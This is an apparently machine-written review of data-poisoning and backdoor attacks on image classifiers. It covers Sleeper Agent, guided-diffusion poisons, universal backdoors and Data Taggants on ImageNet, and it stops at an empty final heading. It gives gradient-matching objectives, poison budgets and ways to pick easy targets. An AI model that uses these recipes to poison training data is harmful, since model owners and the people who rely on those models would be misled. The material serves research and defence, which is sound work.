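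To predict which images are hard to attack, Xu and colleagues trained networks on clean data and recorded how each test image was classified after every epoch. Their measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of these checks in which the network gave the correct label:

$$\text{EPA}(x)=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[F(x,\theta_{m,n})\text{ gives the correct label}\big]$$

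Here θₘ,ₙ is the weights of network m after epoch n. With 100 networks and 40 epochs, each CIFAR-10 image is checked 4,000 times. An image that the networks classify correctly from early in training onward has an EPA close to 1. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a car photograph with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% of the time on one with an EPA of 0.6775, and 99% of the time on one with an EPA of 0.0275.

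For a larger test, they selected the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of the ten classes. They attacked every image once for each of the nine possible adversarial classes and trained eight victim models per attack, or 72,000 models in all. Attacks on airplanes succeeded in 47.28% of runs for the consistently classified, high-EPA images and in 93.83% for the low-EPA images. The gap was much smaller for cats and dogs, which clean networks classify less accurately.

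The attack succeeded more often on low-EPA images even when clean networks eventually classified them correctly. In a test where the attacker wanted airplanes labelled as birds, clean networks reached over 98% confidence in the correct class for the low-EPA images, but the attack still succeeded on these in 90.5% of runs, compared with 46.8% for high-EPA images. Confidence at the end of training was nearly the same in both groups, so it could not have predicted the difference. How consistently networks had classified the image during training was more informative. Existing misclassification therefore does not fully explain the attack's success on low-EPA images, although in 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of target and adversarial class, at least one clean network assigned the adversarial class at the end of training.

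### What a larger budget can buy

EPA mattered more when the attacker had fewer poisons. Dogs were so easy to attack with a 1% budget that the success rate was above 96% for both groups. As Xu and colleagues reduced the budget, the rates moved apart:

| Poison budget | Number of poisons | High-EPA targets | Low-EPA targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 73.8% | 96.3% |
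| 0.25% | 125 | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Adding poisons helps only up to a point when the target is hard. In a separate test with ten images per group, the success rate on high-EPA images rose from 63.8% at a 1% budget to 77.5% at 2%, but was only 72.5% at 5%. The attack reached 70% on low-EPA images with a budget of 0.1%, but needed 1.5%, or 15 times as many poisons, to reach that rate on high-EPA images.

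It is unclear which of these budgets is closest to that of the ImageNet attack. The ImageNet poisons made up 0.05% of the training set but about half of the adversarial class, while 50 poisons on CIFAR-10 are 1% of a class.

EPA is also limited because it gives each image one score, although the image may be easier to push towards some classes than others. Attacks on birds succeeded 60% of the time with the hardest adversarial class and 84% with the easiest. Xu and colleagues therefore added two measures that depend on the adversarial class.

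Poisoning distance starts from a clean network and the gradient that would teach it the wrong label for the target. A search finds the smallest multiple of this gradient that makes the network give that label when subtracted from the weights:

$$\delta=\min\{m>0:\ F(x^t,\theta-m\,g)\text{ gives the adversarial class}\},\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta),y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

A small δ means a short move in the direction the attacker wants is enough, so the attack should be easier. Gradient matching is meant to imitate the same gradient g, so δ measures how far the victim's weights would have to move if the imitation were perfect. The other measure, τ, is an estimated lower bound on the poison budget needed to reach the altered weights.

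Both measures help to rank images with similar EPAs, but neither is reliable for every class. For each of the ten target classes, Xu and colleagues compared the adversarial classes with the highest and lowest success rates. Average δ was smaller for the easier adversarial class in eight of the ten comparisons, and average τ was also smaller in eight. Horses were an exception for both measures. The values also varied so much between images that the averages are a poor guide to any one photograph. Because τ is a lower bound, an attacker cannot use it to determine how many poisons will be enough. For most of these groups it averaged between 0.1% and 0.3%, well below the 1% budget with which many attacks still failed.

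### From small images to ImageNet

These predictions are less reliable when there are more classes. An early version of the paper reported that EPA also worked on TinyImageNet at a 0.05% budget, but that test used only four images from each end of the scale. In the revised version, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that EPA is much less predictive there. They suggest that with more classes and less distinct features, a clean network's predictions fluctuate too much during training to be useful. Their TinyImageNet scores also came from eight clean networks instead of 100, which would make them noisier.

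The experiments on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet did not cover full ImageNet, so we can't tell from them whether the two failed attacks on ImageNet involved hard photographs. The large differences between CIFAR-10 targets make this plausible, but the predictions were weaker on TinyImageNet, which is a reason not to assume that the same images would be hard for the same reasons.

Computing EPA for ImageNet with eight clean ResNet-18 runs would take about 430 GPU-hours, but the same runs would provide scores for all 50,000 validation images. Poisoning distance takes far less computation because it can start from a public pretrained network. On CIFAR-10, computing it for one image and all nine adversarial classes took 1.3 seconds. Someone could quickly calculate it for the ten original ImageNet targets and check whether the two failures had the largest distances, though ten results would be weak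 evidence.

### Which targets should researchers report?

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an attack by its performance on the hardest targets, because an average over random images hides its weaknesses. This makes sense for an attacker who cannot choose the target. The smuggler in the luggage example needs the system to misclassify one particular bag, even if another would be easier. Someone trying to fool a face-recognition system may likewise care about only one face.

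Hard targets are also better for comparing attacks. More than half of the 900 CIFAR-10 cases already succeeded in every run, so a better attack could improve results only in the remaining cases.

But other attackers can choose their target. Someone who wants to embarrass a company may be satisfied with any striking mistake, and a smuggler might have several bags to choose from. These attackers could look for an easy target before making any poisons, and the measures in the paper would help them find one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but consider it limited, since attackers could already find easy targets by trying many attacks.

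For a defender, the worst case is the easiest target. A low success rate on hard images would give false reassurance if an attacker could fool the system with a different photograph. Xu and colleagues similarly advise defenders to look for their most vulnerable images and protect those first, for instance by having a person check the model's answers.

Success rates for individual targets would be more useful than an average or a figure for hard images alone. In the ImageNet experiment behind the 80% result, testing each of the ten targets on eight victim models would require 70 more training runs, or about 3,800 GPU-hours on the original hardware. That would show whether the two failures were hard targets or unlucky runs, but the average would still depend on the same ten photographs.

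## Sleeper Agent and later attacks on ImageNet

A targeted attack can fail because the chosen photograph is hard to make the model misclassify. With a backdoor, one poisoned training run can affect every photograph from a chosen source class, such as otters, that carries the attacker's trigger patch, including photographs taken later.

Early backdoor attackers pasted a trigger patch onto training images and changed their labels, so anyone who looked at the data could notice both. In a hidden-trigger backdoor, the poisoned images keep their correct labels and never contain the patch, which appears only at test time.

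### Why the first hidden trigger failed from scratch

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, built their attack on feature collision. Each poison z looks like a base image b from the adversarial class but has the features of a source image s with the patch p added:

$$\min_z\ \|f(z)-f(s+p)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|z-b\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

The attack repeatedly changed the source image and the patch position while computing the poisons, so that the poisons would cover the whole cluster of patched images and not just one image.

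In their main test, the victim retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, to distinguish two ImageNet classes. With 100 poisons among 800 clean images of the adversarial class, accuracy on patched source images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 98.2%. They also fine-tuned a classifier for all 1,000 classes. It assigned 36% of patched images to the adversarial class with 400 poisons, and 63% with 1,000 poisons.

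These poisons resemble patched images only in the features of one pretrained network. Saha and colleagues expected the attack to weaken if the victim changed those features, and tested this with poisons computed on an earlier layer. The attack did weaken, with accuracy on patched images rising from 50% when the victim retrained one layer to 65% when the victim retrained three. A victim who trains from scratch keeps none of the features the attacker used. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) tried this attack on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with a 1% budget and ε = 16, and it succeeded on only about 4% of patched images.

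In the original results, the older attack reduced accuracy on patched images to 43.7% for random pairs of classes and 42.8% for hand-picked ones. These results don't support Souri and colleagues' additional claim that the attack works only on hand-picked pairs.

### Gradient matching with a patch

Sleeper Agent, which its developers published at a conference in 2022, replaces feature collision with gradient matching. In *Witches' Brew*, the poisons imitate the gradient of one mislabelled photograph. Here they imitate the average gradient of K patched source images, all with the wrong label:

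$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(F(s_j+p,\theta),\,y^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

The attacker takes the images s₁ to s_K from the training set, but the patch has to work on images the attacker has never seen. Averaging over many images, with the patch in random positions, helps it work on these unseen images too.

This was not enough, so Souri and colleagues added two steps. In the first, they select the images in the adversarial class that produce the largest training gradients on the surrogate, and alter only those. An image that the network already classifies with near-certainty contributes almost no gradient, so altering it slightly is unlikely to change the weights much.

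Sleeper Agent also pauses the poison computation at regular intervals to retrain the surrogate on the current poisoned dataset, then continues with the new weights. This addresses a mismatch in *Witches' Brew*, where the surrogate trains only on clean data but the victim trains on the poisons in every epoch and may learn to resist them.

| Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18, 1% budget, ε = 16) | Success rate |
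|---|---|
| Patch in a fixed position | 19% |
| Patch in random positions | 34% |
| Random positions and retraining | 59% |
| Random positions and chosen images | 63% |
| All three | 85% |

The standard errors are 3 to 6 points, so either addition clearly helps, but it's impossible to tell from the table which helps more. The full attack reached 85.27% at a 1% budget and 24.71% at 0.1% (50 images).

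### Why retraining is expensive on ImageNet

Gradient matching is cheap because the attacker processes only the poisons and the target. Retraining brings the rest of the dataset back into the computation:

$$\text{cost}\approx T\cdot E\cdot N\cdot c+M\cdot P\cdot c'$$

T is the number of retrainings, E the epochs in each, and N the size of the training set. M is the number of poison updates and P the number of poisons, while c and c′ are the compute per image in training and in a poison update. On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues retrained twice, for 80 epochs each time, so the first term covers about 205 million images. Updating 640 poisons 250 times covers only 160,000. (The formula leaves out the patched source images, which also take some compute.)

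Training for 160 epochs would take 216 GPU-hours at the 81 minutes per epoch implied by the earlier estimate for MetaPoison. That is over 50 times as long as computing the poisons for *Witches' Brew*, and a smaller budget would hardly reduce this time. The total is still about a fiftieth of the computation projected for MetaPoison, and the researchers used newer, faster GPUs. They limited the retraining to two rounds on ImageNet, compared with four on CIFAR-10.

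### The ImageNet results

The attack started from public torchvision networks. The victim networks always had the same architecture as the surrogate and were trained from scratch for 80 epochs, with the same kind of crops and flips as in *Witches' Brew*. The standard patch was 30 × 30 pixels, or 1.8% of the image.

| Victim | Budget, as published | ε | Patch width (pixels) | Retrainings | Success rate |
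|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 16 | 30 | 2 | 44% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 0.05% | 16 | 30 | 2 | 41% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 16 | 30 | 0 | 22% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 8 | 30 | 2 | 28% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.025% | 16 | 30 | 2 | 27% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 16 | 25 | 2 | 38% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 24 | 25 | 2 | 52% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.05% | 16 | 45 | 2 | 50.5% |

The number of poisoned images is slightly uncertain. Souri and colleagues equate 0.05% of ImageNet with 500 images and 0.025% with 250, but 0.05% is about 640 images, and 500 is 0.04%. Either 500 or 640 images would be a large part of one class.

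They do not state how many ImageNet runs they averaged. They mention 24 runs for one CIFAR-10 test, but the ImageNet rates suggest far fewer. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so if each image got one patch, a single run would give a multiple of 2%. Averages of 24 such runs would rarely be whole numbers, yet six of the eight rates are. The 50.5% rate requires the number of runs to be a multiple of four, and the 27% rate, published as 27.33%, requires a multiple of three. Three or four runs per setting therefore seems a reasonable guess.

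The standard error for the 44% is 6.73 points. With four runs, that would give a 95% interval from about 23% to 65%. The gain from 22% to 44% with retraining is about two and a half standard errors. It is probably real, especially as retraining produced a similar gain on CIFAR-10, but the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

The poisoned networks were less accurate on clean images than one would expect from a hidden attack. ResNet-18 scored 67.8%, compared with 69.8% for a clean network, and MobileNet-V2 scored 68.6%, compared with 71.9%. The clean figures have no error bars and probably come from the torchvision networks, which other people had trained with a different recipe. If so, the gap may have nothing to do with the poisons. On CIFAR-10, where the comparison is fairer, accuracy fell by less than 0.4 points.

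All of Sleeper Agent's black-box tests used CIFAR-10. Poisons computed on one ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on other architectures. With four surrogates, none with the victim's architecture, the average rose to 54%. These tests don't show how well the attack would transfer on ImageNet, where retraining several surrogates would multiply the largest part of the computation.

Souri and colleagues also tried drawing poisons from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the attack succeeded 42% of the time at a 1% budget and 67% at 3%. A single ImageNet class limits the budget to about 0.1% of the training set. An attacker could exceed that limit by drawing poisons from multiple classes, but they did not test this on ImageNet.

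### What a backdoor's success rate measures

The 44% for Sleeper Agent and the 80% for *Witches' Brew* measure different things:

$$\text{targeted:}\ \Pr\big[F(x^t,\theta)\text{ gives }y^{\text{adv}}\big]\qquad\text{backdoor:}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[F(s_j+p,\theta)\text{ gives }y^{\text{adv}}\big]\Big]$$

A targeted attack either works or fails on a given network, whereas a backdoor has a success rate on each network, which is the share of patched test images that the network assigns to the adversarial class. The published figure is the average of these rates over networks. If a network classifies 44% of 50 patched otter photographs as Labradors, the backdoor has worked on 22 photographs that the attacker did not choose in advance.

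Which attack is more useful depends on what the attacker can do at test time. A smuggler who cannot add a sticker to a bag needs a targeted attack, while one who can put a sticker on any of several bags may need only one of them to get through. Extra attempts help less than they would if they were independent, because success depends so much on the pair of classes. Three independent attempts with a 44% chance each would succeed at least once 82% of the time. Souri and colleagues report that the attack worked on almost every patched image for some pairs and at a low rate for others, so an attacker with an unlucky pair would gain little by trying more bags.

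These experiments also added the patch digitally. A camera would capture a real sticker at different angles and in different light.

### Poisons that start from generated pictures

Sleeper Agent chooses the most useful images from an existing class. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) instead generate new images with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, they nudge the image towards one that a classifier would assign to the adversarial class. They also nudge it towards one whose training gradient points in the direction the attacker wants, but they keep this second nudge weak so that the image still looks natural.

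The attacker uses the generated pictures as base images for an ordinary gradient-matching attack. They make more poisons than they need, keep those that best match the adversarial gradient, and use them to replace randomly chosen training images from the same class.

The researchers tested this on full ImageNet with ResNet-18 victim models trained from scratch for 40 epochs. They drew ten random pairs of a target image and an adversarial class and compared their poisons with those of *Witches' Brew*.

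| Poisons | Share of ImageNet | ε | *Witches' Brew* | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.004% | 8 | 0% | 40% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 8 | 10% | 50% |
| 50 | 0.004% | 16 | 0% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.008% | 16 | 20% | 80% |

Each rate is imprecise because it comes from only ten pairs, but generated pictures did better in all four settings. In the last setting, a gap as large as two successes versus eight would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the methods were equally good.

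Geiping and colleagues gave no figure for their smallest ImageNet budget, 128 images, but the *Witches' Brew* column includes a result for a similar one. With 100 poisons and ε = 8, the attack succeeded once in ten, compared with eight times in ten with 640 poisons in the original experiment. The targets differed, but the drop is too large to put down to chance. The 80% rate therefore seems to have depended on altering a large part of the class. A badly run baseline is an unlikely explanation, since Geiping and Fowl are among the paper's authors.

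Guided diffusion needs fewer poisons partly because it gives the attacker more freedom. The bound ε limits how far a poison may differ from its generated base image, but not how far that base image may differ from any real photograph. On CIFAR-10, the generated pictures often took on the colours of the target image. To check that the labels were still correct, Souri and colleagues asked people to classify 500 generated and 500 natural CIFAR-10 pictures. The participants classified 96.8% of the generated pictures and 93% of the natural ones correctly. This check covered the base images before gradient matching altered them, and did not include ImageNet.

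The attacker also needs a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data as the victim's. Public models made this easy for ImageNet, but training one for a private dataset would take a lot of compute and access to much of the data. Another limitation the researchers list is the compute needed to generate images, many of which the attacker discards.

The same approach helped less with backdoors. With 100 poisons on ImageNet and ε = 16, it succeeded on 14% of patched images, averaged over ten pairs of classes, compared with 3.5% for Sleeper Agent. Controlling many unseen images evidently takes more poisons than controlling one known photograph.

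### Backdoors that change the labels

Fowl and Tom Goldstein worked on *Witches' Brew*, Sleeper Agent and the diffusion attack, so the three results are not independent. Two backdoor attacks from other groups also succeeded against full ImageNet training, but both change the labels of the poisoned images.

Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, designed an attack that targets all 1,000 classes at once. The attacker can make the network give any picture a chosen label by adding the trigger for that class. Poisoning hundreds of images for each class would alter over 10% of the dataset, so they designed triggers that reinforce one another.

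The researchers used a pretrained network to describe each class by 30 features, then reduced each feature to a 1 or a 0 depending on whether the class was above or below average on it. The trigger is a small black-and-white grid that displays this 30-digit code. Similar classes get similar codes, so a network that learns the trigger for one class also learns part of the triggers for others. When the researchers poisoned one image in each of 100 classes, the attack's success rate on those classes rose from almost zero to over 70% as they added poisoned images to the other 900 classes.

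The grid is easy to see. Schneider and colleagues also tried blending the code over the whole picture, which needed more poisons. In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce fainter triggers, again with similar patterns for similar classes. All results in the table are for ResNet-18 victim models trained for 90 epochs on about 1.28 million images, and each rate is averaged over all 1,000 classes.

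| Budget | Poisons per class | Visible grid | Blended code | Faint trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 2 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 72.0% |
| 0.39% | 5 | 95.5% | 74.9% | 85.8% |
| 0.62% | 8 | 95.7% | 92.9% | 93.8% |

Lin and colleagues compare their attack mainly with the blended code, which makes the gain at the smallest budget look enormous. The visible grid did better than the faint trigger at every budget, so their gain was mostly in stealth. Their abstract gives a success rate of up to 91.3% for budgets as low as 0.16%, but their main results show 72.0% at that budget. The 91.3% matches the rate in their tests at a 0.62% budget, before they applied any defence.

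The faint triggers also call for caution because Lin and colleagues optimise them to fool a clean, pretrained ResNet-18. A trigger might therefore partly work as an ordinary adversarial example, even on a network that never trained on a poison. Their main results don't include a test on a clean victim, which could rule this out. On a vision transformer, a different type of network, success rose from 5% at the smallest budget to 75% at 0.62%, so at least there, the poisons must cause most of the success.

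Schneider and colleagues also went beyond the usual ImageNet. They trained ResNet-101 networks on larger parts of the full picture collection and used 12,000 poisons each time:

| Training images | Classes | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 million | 2,000 | 0.40% | 99.7% |
| 5.5 million | 4,000 | 0.22% | 91.8% |
| 7.8 million | 6,000 | 0.15% | 47.3% |

The number of poisons per class also fell, from six to two, so the falling success rates do not show that large datasets are inherently safer. In these tests, the attackers had no network trained on the same classes and used the image-and-caption model CLIP to design the triggers.

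Two poisons per class are far fewer than the 500 or so that Sleeper Agent needed for one pair of classes. So few are enough because the attacker changes the labels. A picture of a patched truck labelled "otter" directly supplies the gradient that a clean-label attacker can only imitate. But the workers who checked ImageNet's labels would probably have rejected that picture, so these attacks are a threat mainly where nobody checks the labels or where the attacker can change them after the check.

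### Tests on parts of ImageNet

Many recent papers that report "ImageNet" results use only some of its classes. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-label backdoor whose trigger comes from a fixed formula, so the attacker can design it without a surrogate or any training data. On IN-100, a subset with 100 classes, the attack succeeded on over 83% of triggered images when 0.4% of the training set was poisoned. If the classes are equal in size, that is 40% of one class, roughly the share that Sleeper Agent altered on full ImageNet, but the network has only a tenth as many classes to learn.

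*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) uses 200 randomly chosen classes, or about 260,000 training images. *SAGE* tests its defence against gradient matching with 250 poisons on TinyImageNet, running 20 trials per setting. Smaller datasets make that many trials practical, but the results do not show how well an attack would work in full ImageNet training.

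## Data Taggants: gradient matching under modern ImageNet training

*Witches' Brew* and Sleeper Agent attacked convolutional networks whose training used little more than random crops and flips. Many ImageNet classifiers are now vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, and modern training distorts and blends the pictures much more heavily. The best evidence on whether gradient matching still works under these conditions comes from *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024), which used it to help dataset owners prove that somebody had trained a model on their pictures. The three researchers, from Meta and the École polytechnique, had no part in *Witches' Brew*.

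### Proving ownership with secret images

The dataset's owner picks ten secret keys, each an image paired with a random label, and alters some of the dataset's images so that a network trained on them will assign each key image its paired label. To check a suspect model, the owner needs to see only its ten highest-ranked labels for each key image. A model that never trained on the altered images has a 1% chance of including the right label among those ten for any one key, so it would get two or more of the ten keys right about 0.4% of the time.

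The keys are normally images of random noise, so that no real photograph gets a wrong label. For comparison, Bouaziz and colleagues also used ordinary test images as keys. Data Taggants is targeted poisoning used for a different purpose, with the dataset's owner in the attacker's role and whoever trains on the dataset in the victim's.

The poisons are clean-label, because the owner alters only pictures that already belong to the class named in the key. The standard budget was 0.1% of ImageNet, or 1,281 pictures, with a perturbation bound of ε = 16. Ten keys shared this budget, which left about 128 poisons for each, roughly a tenth of a class. For each key image kᵢ with label yᵢ, the owner solves a separate matching problem:

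$$\min_{\Delta}\ -\cos\Big(\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(k_i,\theta),y_i\big),\ \sum_{j\in S_i}\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(t_r(x_j+\Delta_j),\theta),y_i\big)\Big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{perc}}$$

Sᵢ is the group of pictures assigned to the key, and t₁ to t_R are random augmentations. The cosine term is the objective of *Witches' Brew*, except that it averages the gradient over R augmented versions of each poison at every step. The last term is a perceptual penalty, which uses the features of another network to estimate how visible the changes are to a person. It makes the poisons less conspicuous, but it may also weaken them, since they are no longer optimised for gradient matching alone.

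Bouaziz and colleagues computed poisons for 20 candidate keys, with eight restarts each, and kept the ten whose poisons matched best. This selection favours the attacker, whereas Geiping and colleagues reported all ten of the targets they drew. For most settings, Bouaziz and colleagues then trained four victim networks on the same poisoned dataset, each starting from different random weights.

### What stronger augmentation does to a poison

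The main victim model was DeiT-small, a vision transformer with 21 million weights. It trained for 100 epochs under one of two augmentation schemes. The simple scheme resized, cropped and flipped the pictures, much as in 2020. The strong scheme added greyscale, blur, colour changes and solarisation, which inverts bright pixels, as well as Mixup and CutMix, which combine pairs of pictures.

Mixup blends two training pictures and their labels in the same proportion. If one of them is a poison x + Δ with label y, and the other is a clean picture z with label y′, the network trains on

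$$\tilde{x}=w\,(x+\Delta)+(1-w)\,z,\qquad \tilde{y}=w\,y+(1-w)\,y'$$

where w is a random weight between 0 and 1. At w = 0.5, a pixel change of 16 levels shrinks to 8, and half of the label belongs to another class. The gradient also depends on z, which the attacker cannot predict. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and divides the label according to area, so a poison may lose part of its perturbation altogether.

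*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) explains that a successful poison creates a small "gerrymandered" class region around the target, surrounded by pictures with other labels. Mixup tends to smooth such regions away because it trains the network on points between pictures. In a test with a visible backdoor patch on a tenth of one class's pictures, Mixup reduced the attack's success rate from 57% to 42%, and CutMix to 23%.

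The results for gradient matching are more mixed. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) reports success rates on ImageNet of 50% when Mixup combined two pictures and 30% when it combined four. In a wider set of tests, the attack succeeded 5% of the time against four-picture Mixup, but 55% of the time when the attacker adapted the poisons to the defence. MaxUp, which trains the network on the hardest of several altered versions of each picture, was the most effective augmentation against an adaptive attacker, though 20% of attacks still succeeded.

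### Photographs as targets

The table gives results for DeiT-small at the 0.1% budget. "Top-1" is the attack success rate, and "top-10" also counts cases where the chosen label was among the network's top ten predictions.

| Surrogate's augmentation | Victim's augmentation | Photographs, top-1 | Photographs, top-10 | Noise, top-1 | Noise, top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Simple | 15% | 60% | 57.5% | 100% |
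| Strong | Strong | 0% | 27.5% | 10% | 87.5% |
| Simple | Strong | 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 32.5% |
| Strong | Simple | 0% | 16% | 1.7% | 15% |
| Strong | Strong, 800 epochs | 0% | 0% | 10% | 85% |

When both the attacker and the victims used strong augmentation, no victim model gave any of the photographs its chosen label. The poisons did have some effect, since the chosen label reached the top ten in 11 of 40 cases, and chance alone would produce fewer than one. But a top-ten ranking is of little use to an attacker who needs the chosen label to come first.

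Even this effect disappeared when the victims trained for 800 epochs, the full recipe for this network. Accuracy on clean images rose from about 64% to 79%, and the chosen label no longer reached the top ten for any photograph. The noise keys remained almost as effective after the same training. A plausible reason is that longer training strengthens a network's preference for the correct label on real photographs, whereas noise has no correct label.

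The attack succeeded on photographs only with simple augmentation, in 6 of 40 cases. The published standard deviation of 17.3 points implies that at least one of the four networks gave none of the ten photographs the intended wrong label, and at least one gave it to three or four. All four networks had trained on the same poisons, so much of the outcome depended on the training run.

The 40 failures are weaker evidence than they appear because they involve only ten photographs. The exact 95% interval for the success rate would be 0% to 9% if the runs were independent, and 0% to 31% if each photograph always gave the same result. The correct upper limit is probably between these two, and even 31% is far below 80%.

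The attack's success depended as much on whether the attacker matched the victim's augmentation as on how strong that augmentation was. When the victim used strong augmentation, poisons computed with the strong scheme put the chosen label in the top ten for 27.5% of photographs, compared with only 2.5% for poisons computed with the simple one. When the victim used simple augmentation, preparing for the strong scheme reduced the top-10 rate from 60% to 16%, so an attacker can't rely on preparing for the heaviest augmentation.

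### Mislabelled copies

As a baseline, Bouaziz and colleagues added what gradient matching only imitates, mislabelled copies of each photograph, while the victim trained with strong augmentation.

| Images per target | Mislabelled copies, top-1 | Mislabelled copies, top-10 | Gradient matching, top-1 | Gradient matching, top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.5% |
| About 13 | 57.5% | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
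| About 128 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 27.5% |

With 128 mislabelled copies, every network gave every photograph the wrong label. A transformer can therefore learn ten isolated errors among 1.28 million pictures, even when Mixup, CutMix and the other distortions also affect the copies. The clean-label poisons fail because they imitate mislabelled copies poorly, and 128 of them had less effect than 13 such copies.

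The 7.5% in the top row is a reason for caution about small numbers. One faintly altered picture per target is unlikely to have moved a label into the top ten, particularly as 13 pictures per target had no such effect. Some of the random labels were probably plausible for their photographs anyway.

The researchers also tried a cruder method, overlaying each target on its poisons at 20% opacity, much like the 30% overlay in *Poison Frogs!* When the targets were photographs, the chosen label did not reach the top ten predictions at any budget. Gradient matching did better and changed the pictures less.

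### Why noise is easier

Noise keys gave much better results than photographs, so the paper recommends them. They are weaker evidence about targeted attacks, though, because the networks may not have learned the ten keys separately.

With strong augmentation on both sides, the top-1 rate for noise was 10% in all four networks, so each network ranked the correct label first for exactly one of the ten keys. This would happen if a network could hardly tell the noise images apart and ranked the labels in the same order for all of them. The top label would then be right for only one key, but most of the ten labels could still appear in the top ten.

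The results from adding copies support this explanation. When the researchers added about 13 copies of each noise image, the right label was always in the top ten but came first in only 15% of cases. With the same number of copies of each photograph, the right label came first in 57.5% of cases, and photographs are easy to tell apart. With simple augmentation, the networks did distinguish many of the noise keys, perhaps because that scheme doesn't teach a network to ignore fine detail.

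An attacker needs to change the label that the network gives one particular photograph, even though the network has learned the correct label from hundreds of similar pictures. The 87.5% top-10 rate for noise does not measure success at that task.

### From 80% to zero

Geiping and colleagues succeeded on 80% of their ImageNet targets in 2020, but many conditions differed between the two experiments.

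| | *Witches' Brew* | Data Taggants, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Targets sharing the poisoned dataset | 1 | 10 |
| Poisons per target | 640 | 128 |
| Perturbation bound | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
| Perceptual penalty | No | Yes |
| Victim | ResNet-18 | DeiT-small |
| Augmentation | Crops and flips | Simple or strong |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
| Batch size | 128 | 2,048 |
| Epochs | 40 | 100 |
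| Success rate | 80% | 15% (simple), 0% (strong) |

The number of poisons per target may explain most of the drop from 80% to 15%. When Souri, Bansal and colleagues reran *Witches' Brew* against ResNet-18 with 100 poisons and the same ε = 16, it succeeded on only two of ten targets. Poisoning DeiT-small with 128 poisons per target and simple augmentation succeeded about as often. The similar rates could be a coincidence, since some of the other differences may cancel out, but they give no reason to think that transformers are much harder to poison.

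Sharing the dataset among ten targets may also have hurt the attack. On CIFAR-10, adding targets hurt even when each one kept its full budget. Data Taggants computes a separate set of poisons for each key, but the victim trains on all of them together.

Several features of the training recipe could matter too. Binary cross-entropy treats each of the 1,000 classes as a separate yes-or-no question, which changes the gradients the attacker has to match. A batch of 2,048 pictures holds about two poisons on average, but only one batch in five contains a poison for any given target. The recipe also limits the size of large gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues did not vary these features one at a time.

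Data Taggants compares augmentation schemes with the network and budget held fixed. Under the strong scheme, the success rate fell from 15% to 0% and the top-10 rate fell from 60% to 27.5%. The top-10 result is firmer evidence because it rests on more cases. The comparison does not isolate the effect of Mixup or CutMix, since the strong scheme introduced all its distortions at once. That scheme also produced more accurate networks (about 64% compared with 56%), which may be harder to mislead.

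The experiment was also not a determined attempt to fool a transformer. The photographs served as a comparison for the noise keys, and each target had a fifth as many poisons as in 2020. These results do not rule out that 640 poisons aimed at a single photograph would work under the strong recipe.

### Transfer between ResNets and transformers

Bouaziz and colleagues tested transfer between architectures only with noise keys. They made the test harder by computing the poisons with simple augmentation and training the victims with the strong scheme. The table shows top-10 rates.

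| Victim | Surrogate of the same architecture | Other sizes in the same family | Surrogate from the other family |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-medium | 47.5% | 52.5% to 60% | 10% |
| DeiT-small | 32.5% | 22.5% to 37.5% | 10% |
| DeiT-tiny | 12.5% | 10% to 12.5% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 37.5% | 12.5% to 15% | 12.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 30% | 52.5% to 62.5% | 10% |
| ResNet-18 | 55% | 22.5% to 55% | 10% |

Knowing the exact architecture helped little. The matching surrogate clearly beat every other member of its family only for ResNet-50. Matching the family mattered much more, because poisons computed on a ResNet had little effect on transformers, and vice versa. ResNets were not consistently easier to mark than transformers, which again suggests that architecture alone does not explain the drop from 80%.

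The rates of about 10% between families may not reflect any transfer. The paper combines the four victims' results as if they were independent, but all four saw the same keys with the same labels. If untouched networks tend to rank labels for noise in a similar way, a label that ranks high by chance would count as a success in all four. The chance of at least one such match among ten random labels is also about 10%.

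The top-1 rates in these tests never exceeded 10%. With such a small budget per target, this recipe looks unlikely to succeed for an attacker who wants to change the label of a real photograph and knows neither the architecture nor the augmentation.

### The computing cost

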